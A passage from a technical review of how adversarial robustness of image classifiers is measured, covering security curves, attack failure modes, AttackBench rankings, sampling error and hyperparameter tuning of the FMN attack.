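| APGD, first search step | 3.6 s | 4.1 s | 0.062 |
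| APGD, four search steps | 14.5 s | 16.1 s | 0.054 |
| APGD, all five search steps | 18.2 s | 20.1 s | 0.054 |

FMN took about a quarter as long as the full APGD search. It took about 30% longer than a single APGD run, so APGD is faster only when an evaluator needs accuracy at a single budget.

The medians differ by only 0.001, which is less than the APGD search's resolution of 1/255 (about 0.004), so they do not show that FMN found smaller perturbations. More search steps, at about 3.6 to 4 seconds each, might have closed the gap.

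The paper's description of the search misprints the next budget as (ε_high − ε_low)/2. It should be the midpoint, (ε_high + ε_low)/2. The printed formula works for the first step, where ε_low is zero. But if an image then withstands 8/255 and not 16/255, the formula gives 4/255, which is useless to test because the image has already withstood 8/255. The correct next budget is 12/255.

Judging from the published medians, the researchers' code seems to have used the correct formula. With true midpoints, the search for an image whose distance lies between 13/255 and 14/255 tries budgets of 16, 8, 12, 14 and 13 (in units of 1/255). The attack succeeds at 16/255 (0.0627) and next at 14/255 (0.0549), in the fourth step. These budgets match the reported 0.062 and 0.054 if the paper truncated them to three decimals. The misprint therefore affects anyone who reimplements the search from the text,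 but probably not the timing.

The test used only one model, one norm and one batch of 128 images. The times also exclude the roughly 263 seconds that Mura and colleagues measured for tuning one FMN configuration. The faster attack saved about 13 to 15 seconds per batch, so it would take about 20 batches, or 2,500 images, to make up the time spent on tuning.

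## How far a measured curve can lie above the true one

Attacks such as FMN and DDN can overestimate minimal distances, which raises the measured security curve. The error may be a fraction of a percentage point or nearly the whole height of the graph.

### Why a found distance is never too small

An input's minimal distance d is the size of the smallest valid perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. A successful attack finds a valid perturbation that does this, so the size of that perturbation, d̂, is at least d. If the attack fails, d̂ is infinite, which is also at least d.

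Now take any budget ε. An input whose minimal distance is larger than ε must also have a found distance larger than ε. Counting found distances therefore includes every input that is really robust at ε, and perhaps some that are not:

(number of inputs with d̂ᵢ > ε) / n ≥ (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / n = ρ(ε).

This is true at every budget, so on a given set of inputs the whole measured curve is an upper bound on the true one.

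The proof assumes that every reported perturbation causes a misclassification and has the reported size. The evaluator can check this by running each final image through the complete model once more, including any preprocessing, and remeasuring its distance from the original. Models with random elements need several passes, because a single wrong label may be due to chance.

Scionis and colleagues use this one-sided error to save computation. If a short attack already puts a new model's curve below that of an established one, a longer attack can only lower it further, so the evaluator can reject the new model early. In their example, the l-infinity curve of C9 after 4,000 queries per image is entirely below that of C6 after 12,000. They conclude that C9 is less robust at every perturbation size. But C6's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it. Proving their conclusion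 would require a lower bound for C6 that is above the upper bound for C9.

### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Certification methods can provide such a bound. For a correctly classified input, they prove that no perturbation up to some size c changes the label, so the minimal distance is larger than c. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and have c ≥ ε, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound on ρ(ε).

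Suppose a weak attack on the ten inputs from earlier finds distances of 0, 1, 3, 6, 7, 12, 12 and 20 (in units of 1/255) and fails on the last two. A certification method gives 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 for the same inputs.

| Budget ε | Certified accuracy | True ρ(ε) | Accuracy under the weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11/255 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

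For three inputs at 8/255, the evaluator has neither a working perturbation nor a proof that none exists. The accuracy measured by the attack is exactly right at this budget, so the whole gap between it and the proven lower bound comes from the loose proof. At 11/255, the proven bound is 30 points below the true accuracy and the attack's measurement is 20 points above it. In a real evaluation the true accuracy is unknown, so the evaluator can't tell from the size of the gap how much of it comes from the attack.

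Certification works mainly on networks designed for it, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that defences without proofs often have much higher estimated robustness than those with proofs. A certificate also covers only the inputs in the test set.

### Why attacks miss adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reported that in 2019 about one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. It also included a checklist for evaluators, but researchers later found faulty evaluations in 13 defences published after it. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues tried to automate the checks. They described six ways a gradient-based attack can fail and wrote a test for each.

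The tests covered seven defences, with 100 images for each. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models. The table compares robust accuracy under the original attack, two versions of APGD, and an attack repaired based on which tests it failed.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
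| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The tests found no problems in two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound. In these, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for an undefended network and to 48% for an adversarially trained one.

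Several of the seven defences leave the attack without a usable gradient. Defensive distillation produces such extreme outputs that the gradient rounds to zero, so the repaired attack computes the loss from the logits instead. The JPEG defence compresses each image before classifying it, and compression has no useful derivative. Its developers had attacked the network without the compression step, hoping the resulting images would also fool the full system. The repaired attack includes compression in the forward pass but treats it as having no effect in the backward pass, so the gradient can pass through.

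With k-winners-take-all, the attack can compute gradients, but the loss is so irregular that they predict it poorly even at nearby points. The repaired attack averages the loss over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. Random input transformations cause a similar problem, because the gradient changes every time the model runs.

Other failures come from the attack itself. The original evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defence used only 10 steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. A badly chosen step size or other hyperparameter can also make the measured accuracy too high. To detect an unfinished search, Pintor and colleagues check whether the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.

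They also found a bug in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the last image of the run, even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. This hid successful attacks on 23% of the images for k-winners-take-all and 33% for random transformations. In a minimum-norm attack, the same bug can also make a distance too large when the last image is misclassified but an earlier misclassified image was closer to the original.

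For four of the seven defences, the better of the two APGD versions comes within 2 points of the repaired attack. It falls well short on k-winners-take-all, random transformations and JPEG compression, which need an attack adapted to the way they disturb the gradient. No single loss works well on every defence either. The DLR loss does much better on defensive distillation but much worse on Deep Neural Rejection, because that model gives nearly equal class scores to images unlike its training data, which brings the denominator of the DLR loss close to zero.

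### What the shape of the curve can reveal

An evaluator can tell that some measured curves are too high without knowing the true one. With an l-infinity budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the model gives every image the same label. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so accuracy cannot be higher than chance. In the other norms, turning any CIFAR-10 image grey takes a budget of at most about 27.7 in l2, 1,536 in l1 and 3,072 changed values in l0.

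These limits are far beyond the budgets of interest, but real images give tighter ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that on MNIST the median l2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. If a model labels those neighbours correctly, its median minimal distance must also be below 9, and an attack that finds a larger median has done worse than replacing each digit with its neighbour.

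An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every input. Pintor and colleagues ran this test on six more published defences, using APGD and ten images per model. On five of the defences, the attack failed on two to five of the ten images. They concluded that the published evaluations of all six were unreliable.

That conclusion seems too strong for accuracy at 8/255, because a search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well close to it. One of the five defences was by Rebuffi and colleagues, and APGD reduced its accuracy at 8/255 to 64% or 65%, depending on the loss. Scionis and colleagues later tested a model from the same group on 1,000 images. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 61.9%, and so did a much longer combination of minimum-norm attacks. The difference of two or three points from the APGD results is small for a test on 100 images.

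The result for the sixth defence, by Stutz and colleagues, is much more worrying. The unlimited attack failed on all ten images, and accuracy at 8/255 was 90%. Cinà and colleagues list a model from that group with a clean accuracy of 89.92%, so the attack apparently did not lower accuracy at all. Scionis and colleagues measured 0.0% at 8/255 with AutoAttack, which includes APGD. The researchers may have set up the model differently, but the unlimited attack's failure indicated that the measured accuracy could be up to 90 points too high.

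A curve can also reach zero and still be badly wrong. If an attack doubled every minimal distance, its curve would have a normal shape and end at zero, but the median would be twice the true value. Cinà and colleagues found something close to this with Foolbox's version of DeepFool on CIFAR-10 under l2. It eventually caused a misclassification on 98.6% of inputs, but its distances were among the worst in their benchmark. Checking whether the curve reaches zero does reveal the problem with Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which succeeded on only 38.3% of inputs.

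Another common check is that accuracy never rises as the budget grows. This is useful for separate runs of PGD, but a curve drawn from one list of distances always passes, even if the attack is poor.

The remaining checks require more attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the results change. At 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one case needed a million. The paper also recommends trying black-box attacks and at least 10,000 random perturbations per input. These should almost never succeed where a gradient attack fails. If they do, the gradients are probably misleading.

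### The attack frontier

Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each input also gives a better curve, called the attack frontier. Each distance comes from a real misclassification, so the frontier is still an upper bound on the true curve, and it is never above the curve from any of the attacks alone.

When combining attacks, the evaluator has to take the smallest distance found for each input before computing accuracy. Suppose two attacks both find the exact minimal distance for every one of the ten inputs except the fourth and fifth, whose minimal distances are 5/255 and 6/255. For these two inputs, the first attack finds 5/255 and 10/255, and the second finds 10/255 and 6/255. Each attack alone gives an accuracy of 0.6 at 8/255, so choosing the better attack also gives 0.6. Taking the minimum for each input gives the true accuracy of 0.5.

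Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, made an early and very large comparison of this kind. They divided known attacks into interchangeable parts: four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers, and two optional steps. These parts form 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations, 568 of them new.

One study tested attacks on seven datasets and built a lower envelope from the lowest model accuracy that any attack produced at each budget. It then ranked the attacks by the area between their curves and this envelope. The budgets included the amount of computation as well as perturbation size. The best attack depended heavily on the type of data, the model's defences and the definition of the budget.

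An envelope of whole curves can lie above the input-by-input frontier. In the example with two attacks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the envelope would give an accuracy of 0.6 and the frontier 0.5.

### Attack optimality

Cinà and colleagues turned the distance between an attack's curve and the frontier into a score from 0 to 1. For one model,

attack optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A_frontier).

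Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and A_attack and A_frontier are the areas under the two curves from 0 to ε₀. The score ranges from 0 for an attack that never succeeds, whose curve stays flat at the clean accuracy and has area ρ(0)·ε₀, to 1 for an attack that matches the frontier on every input.

For the weak attack on the ten inputs, suppose that other attacks in the pool find all the minimal distances, so that the frontier is the true curve:

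1. The clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 31/255. In units of 1/255, the flat line has an area of 0.9 × 31 = 27.9.
2. The area under the frontier is the mean of the minimal distances, which is 10.
3. The two inputs on which the weak attack failed count as 31 each, because the area stops there. The ten distances then add up to 123, which gives an area of 12.3.
4. The score is (27.9 − 12.3) / (27.9 − 10) = 15.6/17.9 = 0.87.

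The area under the weak attack's curve is 23% too large, so this score of 0.87 doesn't mean that the distances are 13% too large. The error at any one budget can be greater or smaller than that. The measured curve is exact at 8/255 and 20 points too high at 11/255.

One very resistant input can also raise the score. If the weak attack had found 26/255 and 31/255 on the last two inputs, it would score 16.1/17.9 = 0.90. If the most resistant input's distance were 60/255 instead of 31/255 for both the attack and the frontier, the score would rise to 39.3/41.1 = 0.96, although the attack's errors on the other nine inputs would be the same.

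A more basic limitation is that the frontier also comes from attacks. If every attack in the pool gets stuck on the same images, the frontier lies above the true curve, and the best attack can still score close to 1.

### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues used this score to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models, using the full test set, and 35 of them on four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images. That makes 650 pairs of implementation and model, although the paper gives a total of 815. They kept the default settings, apart from shortening the CW search.

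AttackBench enforces its limit of 2,000 queries per input with a wrapper around the model that counts forward and backward passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without making further progress.

For fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, Cinà and colleagues used ten runs per input to search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. For l-infinity, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget until the attack succeeds or, if the first run succeeds, halves it until the attack fails. The remaining runs are a binary search. For an input with a minimal distance of 11/255, the search would run a perfect attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 12, 10, 11, 10.5 and 10.75 (in units of 1/255) and return 11/255. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each gets about 200.

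The table shows the highest average score for each norm, along with FMN's score where it was among the top five. "Targeted APGD" runs APGD towards several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | FMN on CIFAR-10 | FMN on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% | 85.3% | 87.5% |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% | 90.4% | not in top five |
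| l2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| l-infinity | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% | not in top five | 98.2% |

A fixed-budget attack combined with a search can measure a security curve better than a minimum-norm attack. Under l-infinity, the most widely used norm, one such attack ranked first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet it took only 7% longer than FMN. On CIFAR-10 it was much slower, at 626 seconds compared with 285 for PDPGD, partly because of the software. AdvLib is the only one of the libraries that lets an attack use a different budget for each image in a batch, and the fast ImageNet result came from AdvLib.

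The scores behind these averages differ widely between models. DDN ranked first under l2 on two of the five CIFAR-10 models, but it was not among the top seven implementations on k-winners-take-all, where the seventh scored 83.5%. The frontier for this model is probably also too high. Pintor and colleagues reduced the same defence's accuracy far below what APGD achieved by averaging over random noise, and AttackBench lists no attack designed to do that. A score of 96% on k-winners-take-all may therefore greatly overstate how close an implementation is to the true curve.

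Cinà and Rony, who share first authorship of AttackBench, also led the development of σ-zero and DDN respectively, and each attack was at the top of a ranking. The shared query limit and default settings leave little room for favouring one attack, but 2,000 queries suit methods designed for about 1,000 steps better than slower ones such as CW. The rankings come from the paper's May 2025 version. New attacks can be added to the benchmark, and any that lowers the frontier changes the scores of the older ones.

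The paper announces five programming errors but describes only three, all of which cause crashes:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if it cannot find a misclassified starting image for every input in a batch.
- The Torchattacks version of DeepFool can crash because it looks up a class number that does not exist.
- Foolbox's l0 version of FMN crashes with a similar indexing error when it projects the perturbation.

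Poor default settings can raise a curve without causing a crash that would alert the evaluator. The original version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under l1, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the queries before the search reaches small budgets.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack measures robust accuracy only on the test images, and another random set of images would give a slightly different curve. For n inputs, the 95% margin of error at one budget is approximately

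1.96 × √(ρ(1 − ρ)/n).

With 1,000 inputs and ρ = 0.5, the margin is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. It is 10 points with 100 inputs, as in the tests by Pintor and colleagues, and 1 point with the full CIFAR-10 test set. The margin shrinks towards the ends of the curve, to under 2 points for 1,000 inputs when ρ is 0.9 or 0.1.

These margins apply to one budget chosen in advance. To cover the whole curve at once, the evaluator can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a band of √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) on each side for n inputs, or 4.3 points for 1,000 inputs.

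Sampling error can make a model look better or worse than it is, while attack error can only make it look better. Testing more images reduces the sampling error but not the attack error, which requires a stronger attack. The measured curve is proven to be an upper bound only for the images tested, so an unlucky sample could put it slightly below the true curve for images in general.

When an evaluator compares two models on the same images, much of the sampling error cancels out, because images that are easy to attack on one model are often easy to attack on the other. Only the images on which the models differ affect the result. If b is the share of images on which only the first model is robust and c the share on which only the second is, the difference in accuracy is b − c, with a margin of

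1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Suppose two models have robust accuracies of 52% and 50%, each measured on 1,000 images. If the models were tested on separate sets of images, the margin of error for the 2-point difference is 4.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same images, and 4% of the images have only the first model robust while 2% have only the second, the margin is 1.5 points, so the first model's lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of images.

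Two attacks on the same model and images are even easier to compare. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack left C6 with 64.2% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5, while their combination of attacks left 62.7%. The difference is 15 of the 1,000 images, and sampling error doesn't affect it, so AutoAttack must have missed a working perturbation on at least that many.

Testing two models on the same images does not correct for an attack that works well on one and badly on the other. In the tests by Pintor and colleagues, the accuracy measured with APGD and the DLR loss was 68 points higher for the defence "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" than for ensemble diversity. Under the repaired attacks, the two defences had accuracies of 1% and 0%.

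## What tuning the attack's hyperparameters does to the curve

The evaluator chooses an attack's hyperparameters, such as its step size, before the run. With poor settings, the attack misses small perturbations, so the distances it finds are too large and the measured security curve is too high. Better settings can lower the curve without any change to the model, but finding them takes computation and can make comparisons unfair.

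### Loss, step size, schedule, momentum and optimiser

The loss is the function whose gradient the attack follows. FMN uses the margin, while APGD usually uses cross-entropy or the DLR loss. Mura and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR on nine defended CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. DLR gave the lower robust accuracy on seven models, by up to 3.5 points, and cross-entropy gave the lower one on the other two, by 0.3 and 0.6 points. An evaluator who always uses the same loss will therefore overestimate the robust accuracy of some models more than others.

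The step size can be too small or too large. Suppose an l-infinity attack moves every colour value by 0.04/255 in its first step and then shrinks the step to zero over 200 steps with cosine decay. No value can move more than about 4/255 in total. In the ten-input example, with minimal distances of 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 31 (in units of 1/255), the attack cannot succeed on the last seven inputs, so the measured curve stays at 0.7 however large the budget becomes.

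If the step is more than twice the current budget, projection sends nearly every value to its upper or lower limit, depending only on the sign of the latest gradient. This erases the progress of earlier steps. The search then tests almost only perturbations that change every value by the full budget.

The schedule determines how the step size shrinks. FMN's cosine decay follows a fixed timetable. Another common rule cuts the step size when the loss has not improved for several steps. The standard version of this rule, written for training networks, tracks the average loss over a batch, so it can cut the step size for an image on which the attack is still making progress. Mura and colleagues rewrote it to track each image's loss separately.

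Momentum adds part of the previous step to the new one. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it helps APGD because the attack's first steps are large and momentum smooths the path. Too much momentum can carry the search past a small perturbation that a slower search would find.

The optimiser turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all colour values, while Adam gives each value its own, based on its recent gradients. AdaMax is a variant of Adam that scales the step by the largest recent gradient. Optimisers can also include weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training. An attack optimises the perturbation instead of the weights, so weight decay pulls the perturbation towards zero.

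### How far a bad combination can lift the curve

Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, tried FMN with two losses, two optimisers and four schedules on nine defended CIFAR-10 models. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average robust accuracy over the nine models was 64% to 68% with the margin loss and 83% to 96% with cross-entropy, depending on the optimiser and schedule. The published AutoAttack results for these models average 64%.

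In the worst cases, two models appeared to have 100% robust accuracy, although AutoAttack had reduced their accuracy to 71% and 67%. The search had already tuned the step size and other hyperparameters for each combination, so a bad loss produced these results even with tuned settings.

The individual figures are imprecise. They are all even numbers of percentage points, which suggests that each came from only 50 images. That would give an accuracy near 66% a margin of error of about 13 points. But the gap between the losses, averaged over nine models, is at least 15 points, which is much too large to be chance.

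Cross-entropy did far better in the version of the attack that Mura and colleagues published a year later. On one model, a combination that used cross-entropy came second, with a median distance only 0.4% above the best. The 2023 version kept FMN's initial estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, which makes sense only for the margin loss. The later version dropped that estimate, so cross-entropy's worse results in 2023 may have come partly from using it with a formula designed for another loss.

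### What the 2021 claim of robustness covered

Pintor and colleagues described FMN as "robust to hyperparameter choices" when they introduced it. They tested this by comparing sample-level tuning, which uses the best settings for each image, with dataset-level tuning, which uses the same settings for all images. They consider an attack robust if its distances are not much larger with dataset-level tuning.

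The gap between FMN and the other attacks was even wider on the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues than on the CIFAR-10 model discussed earlier. With dataset-level instead of sample-level tuning, the median number of changed pixels rose from 8 to 152 for the Brendel–Bethge attack and from 9 to 33 for FMN. Under l1 on the same model, the median distance rose from 3.08 to 225.7 for FAB and from 2.95 to 4.18 for FMN. Under l-infinity, FMN's median rose by at most about 6% on any of the seven models when any wrong class counted as a success.

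However, FMN's l0 median more than tripled on the Mądry model, so even FMN can be sensitive to its settings. The test also varied only the step sizes and the starting point, while FMN always used the margin, plain gradient descent and cosine decay. Dataset-level tuning still means tuning for each model, so the results do not show that settings chosen for one model work on another.

The later finding that tuning improves FMN is consistent with the 2021 results. One setting can work well for nearly all images even if a better loss or optimiser would lower the distances for most of them.

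### HO-FMN step by step

Mura and colleagues call their method HO-FMN, where HO stands for hyperparameter optimisation. It treats the loss, optimiser and schedule as interchangeable parts of FMN. A configuration is one combination of these parts, and each configuration has its own numerical settings.

The configurations combine three losses (margin, cross-entropy and DLR) with three optimisers (gradient descent, Adam and AdaMax). Gradient descent can use either cosine decay or the rule that cuts the step size when progress stops. Adam and AdaMax adjust their own steps and have no separate schedule. That gives four pairs of optimiser and schedule for each loss, or 12 configurations.

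For gradient descent, the search covers these ranges:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial step size | 8/255 to 10, on a logarithmic scale |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 to 1 |
| Dampening, which reduces the weight of the new gradient | 0 to 0.2 |

Testing five values of each setting would take 5⁴ = 625 runs for one configuration. HO-FMN uses Bayesian optimisation instead, which predicts from earlier runs which settings are worth trying. For each model and configuration, it works as follows:

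1. Choose eight sets of values spread evenly over the ranges by a quasi-random method.
2. Run FMN with each set and record the median distance it finds.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the median for untested settings and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Use the predictions to choose the next set of values, run FMN with it and add the result to the record.
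5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 32 trials, then keep the settings with the lowest median.

In the last stage, Mura and colleagues rank the 12 tuned configurations by their medians and run the best three on 1,000 images that they did not use for tuning.

The choice in step 4 has to balance settings that look good against settings about which little is known. A common rule is to choose the settings h with the largest expected improvement,

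EI(h) = E[max(m_best − m(h), 0)],

where m_best is the lowest median so far and m(h) is the uncertain median for h. Suppose the lowest median so far is 0.050. For settings A, the Gaussian process predicts 0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. For settings B, it predicts 0.051 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The expected improvement is about 0.0010 for A and 0.0011 for B. The search tries B next, although its predicted median is worse than the best so far, because the prediction is so uncertain that B could turn out much better.

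HO-FMN uses noisy expected improvement, a version that allows for random error in the measured medians. A setting may seem the best so far only by chance, so this version also accounts for the uncertainty about m_best.

Equation 7 in the paper has the improvement the wrong way round, so as printed it would favour settings with larger medians. The researchers used an existing library for the search, so the error probably affects only readers who program the search from the text.

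The 2023 version had no DLR loss and no AdaMax, but it included two more schedules and variants of both optimisers. It used a different search method with a scheduler for the trials, and tuned on 100 images instead of 4,096. For gradient descent, Floris and colleagues list weight decays of about 0.9 and momentum of about 0.01. They probably swapped the two labels, since 0.9 is typical for momentum and the weight decays they found for Adam were between 0.02 and 0.05.

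### Results on 12 defended models

The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for the nine CIFAR-10 models. "APGD" is the lower of the two accuracies measured with the cross-entropy and DLR losses. "Top configuration" is the one with the lowest median in tuning, and "best of three" is the lowest accuracy that any of the three best configurations reached on the test images.

| Model | Default FMN | APGD | Top configuration | Best of three |
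|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| M2 | 71.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| M3 | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| M4 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| M5 | 67.9% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| M6 | 66.4% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| M7 | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| M8 | 63.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| M9 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |

The top configuration lowers robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points compared with default FMN, with an average of 2.7 points. On the three ImageNet models, at a budget of 4/255, it lowers robust accuracy by 1.9 to 2.6 points compared with default FMN and by 0.5 to 1.1 points compared with APGD.

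Default FMN may be easy to improve on. Mura and colleagues set its initial step size to 1.0, while the smallest Pintor and colleagues tried for l-infinity on CIFAR-10 was 10. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a better step size, which users can also set in the 2021 version.

The paper reports that HO-FMN beats APGD on all but two of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but this holds only if the best of three configurations is picked for each model. An evaluator would have to run all three on the test images to know which is best. The top configuration alone beats APGD on four models, ties on one and loses on four. On M2 and M3, the difference is one image out of 1,000. APGD was also run twice, once with each loss, but the count is the same against APGD with DLR alone. Against APGD with cross-entropy alone, the top configuration wins on all nine models.

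The configuration combining gradient descent, cosine decay and DLR ranked among the top three for all nine CIFAR-10 models and first for six. On the test images, it did at least as well as the top-ranked configuration on every model and beat APGD on six. Tuning only this configuration would have taken a twelfth of the computation and given equal or better results at 8/255. However, this is known only in hindsight and may not hold for other models. On ImageNet, the configuration was in the top three for only one of the three models.

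Mura and colleagues attribute DLR's success to its independence from the scale of the logits, which makes the step size easier to tune. This explanation does not fit their l-infinity attack well, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient value, and multiplying a loss by a positive constant leaves the signs unchanged. A more likely reason is that DLR's denominator changes with the image, so its gradient can point in a different direction from the gradient of the margin.

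The search may also have missed the best settings, which could lie outside the ranges it allowed. In five of the 27 top-three configurations for CIFAR-10, the step size was the lowest allowed. For one ImageNet model, the top configuration had the largest allowed step size, momentum and dampening.

### A lower median does not guarantee a lower curve

HO-FMN minimises the median distance, which describes only the middle of the curve. If one set of hyperparameters gives distances no larger than another's on every input, its median is no larger and its curve is no higher at any budget. But one set may do better on some inputs and worse on others, and then the set with the smaller median can still have the higher curve at some budgets.

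Suppose an evaluator tries two sets of hyperparameters on the ten inputs. With set P, the attack finds distances of 0, 2.5, 4.5, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 26 and 40. With set Q, it finds 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 11.5, 14, 20 and 31.

| | True value | Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 7.5/255 | 7.5/255 | 8.5/255 |
| Mean distance | 10/255 | 11.8/255 | 10.25/255 |
| Accuracy at 4/255 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
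| Accuracy at 9/255 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy at 24/255 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

HO-FMN would select P because P has the lower median distance. P's curve is exact near the middle but 10 points too high at both 4/255 and 24/255. An evaluator who minimised the area under the curve, which equals the mean distance, would choose Q.

In the CIFAR-10 results, the lowest medians are between about 11/255 and 13/255, well above the 8/255 budget at which Mura and colleagues compare the attacks. On four of the nine models (M1 to M4), the configuration with the lowest median was 0.4 to 0.7 points worse at 8/255 than the best of the three. This could be because the budgets differ or because tuning and testing used different images.

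An evaluator who cares mainly about 8/255 could minimise robust accuracy at that budget, but the curve may then be less accurate at other budgets. Accuracy on a small batch also changes in steps, so it gives the search less information about small improvements than distances do. The mean uses every distance but needs a cap for inputs on which the attack fails, because one infinite distance would make the mean infinite. The median avoids this problem as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs.

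### Tuning images and test images

A successful perturbation is valid no matter how the evaluator chose the hyperparameters, so tuning on the test images cannot push the curve below the true one for those images. Sample-level tuning uses the test images in this way, and its only drawback for the curve is the extra computation.

Claims about the attack itself should be tested on images that weren't used to choose its settings. The best of many trials usually looks better than it will on new images, because some of its success is luck. Mura and colleagues tested the chosen settings on 1,000 new images.

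The ImageNet results suggest that luck played a part in tuning. For model M11, the top configuration had a median distance of 0.0124 (about 3.2/255) on the tuning images, so the attack fooled the model on at least half of them at 4/255. On the test images, the model still classified 60.0% correctly under the same attack at that budget. M12 shows a similar mismatch, with a median distance of about 3.6/255 on the tuning images and 58.8% accuracy at 4/255 on the test images.

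A likely cause is the small number of images in each trial. Mura and colleagues report that each trial ran FMN on a batch of 128 images. For CIFAR-10 they set aside 4,096 images, enough to give each of the 32 trials its own batch. They do not say whether each trial used a new batch, but if each did, the lowest median would tend to come from a trial with unusually fragile images.

Medians from 128 images can vary a lot. For M9, the configuration with gradient descent, cosine decay and DLR had a median of 0.0436 in tuning and 0.053 in the timing test against APGD, which also used 128 images. The medians of the top three configurations for each CIFAR-10 model differ by less than 3%, so their order may be partly due to chance. Using the same images in every trial would remove most of this noise from the comparison.

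### The cost of tuning

Mura and colleagues measured 7.5 seconds for one FMN run of 200 steps on 128 images. At that rate, the 32 trials account for about 239 of the 263 seconds needed to tune one configuration. The Gaussian process and the rest of the search added about a tenth to the time.

Tuning one configuration saves time overall, compared with the five-step APGD search, once the attack runs on more than about 2,300 to 2,500 images. Tuning all 12 would take about 53 minutes and save time only beyond 27,000 to 30,000 images, about three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

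These calculations are rough because they combine measurements from different setups. An FMN run on 128 images took about 7.5 seconds in the tuning measurements but about 5 seconds in the comparison with APGD. If 7.5 seconds is more typical, the time savings are smaller and take longer to make up for the time spent tuning.

For a typical test on 1,000 images, the APGD search would take about two and a half minutes at the measured speed. Tuning a single FMN configuration takes more than four minutes before the attack begins. Tuning FMN therefore doesn't save time on a test of this size, and is worthwhile only if it finds smaller perturbations.

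With two queries per step, tuning all 12 configurations takes about 19.7 million queries, or 19,700 for each of 1,000 test images, compared with at most 7,566 per image for AutoAttack at one perturbation budget. An evaluator could instead use the computation for tuning one configuration to run FMN about four more times on all 1,000 test images, from different starting points, and keep the smallest distance for each image. Mura and colleagues did not test this alternative, so their results do not show whether tuning is the better use of the computation.

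Mura and colleagues repeat the search for every new model. For the configuration with gradient descent, cosine decay and DLR, the best initial step size ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the nine CIFAR-10 models, and momentum from 0.07 to 0.73. Each model may not need its own settings, though, since very different values may work almost equally well. Attacking each model with the settings tuned for another would test this, but they report no such experiment.

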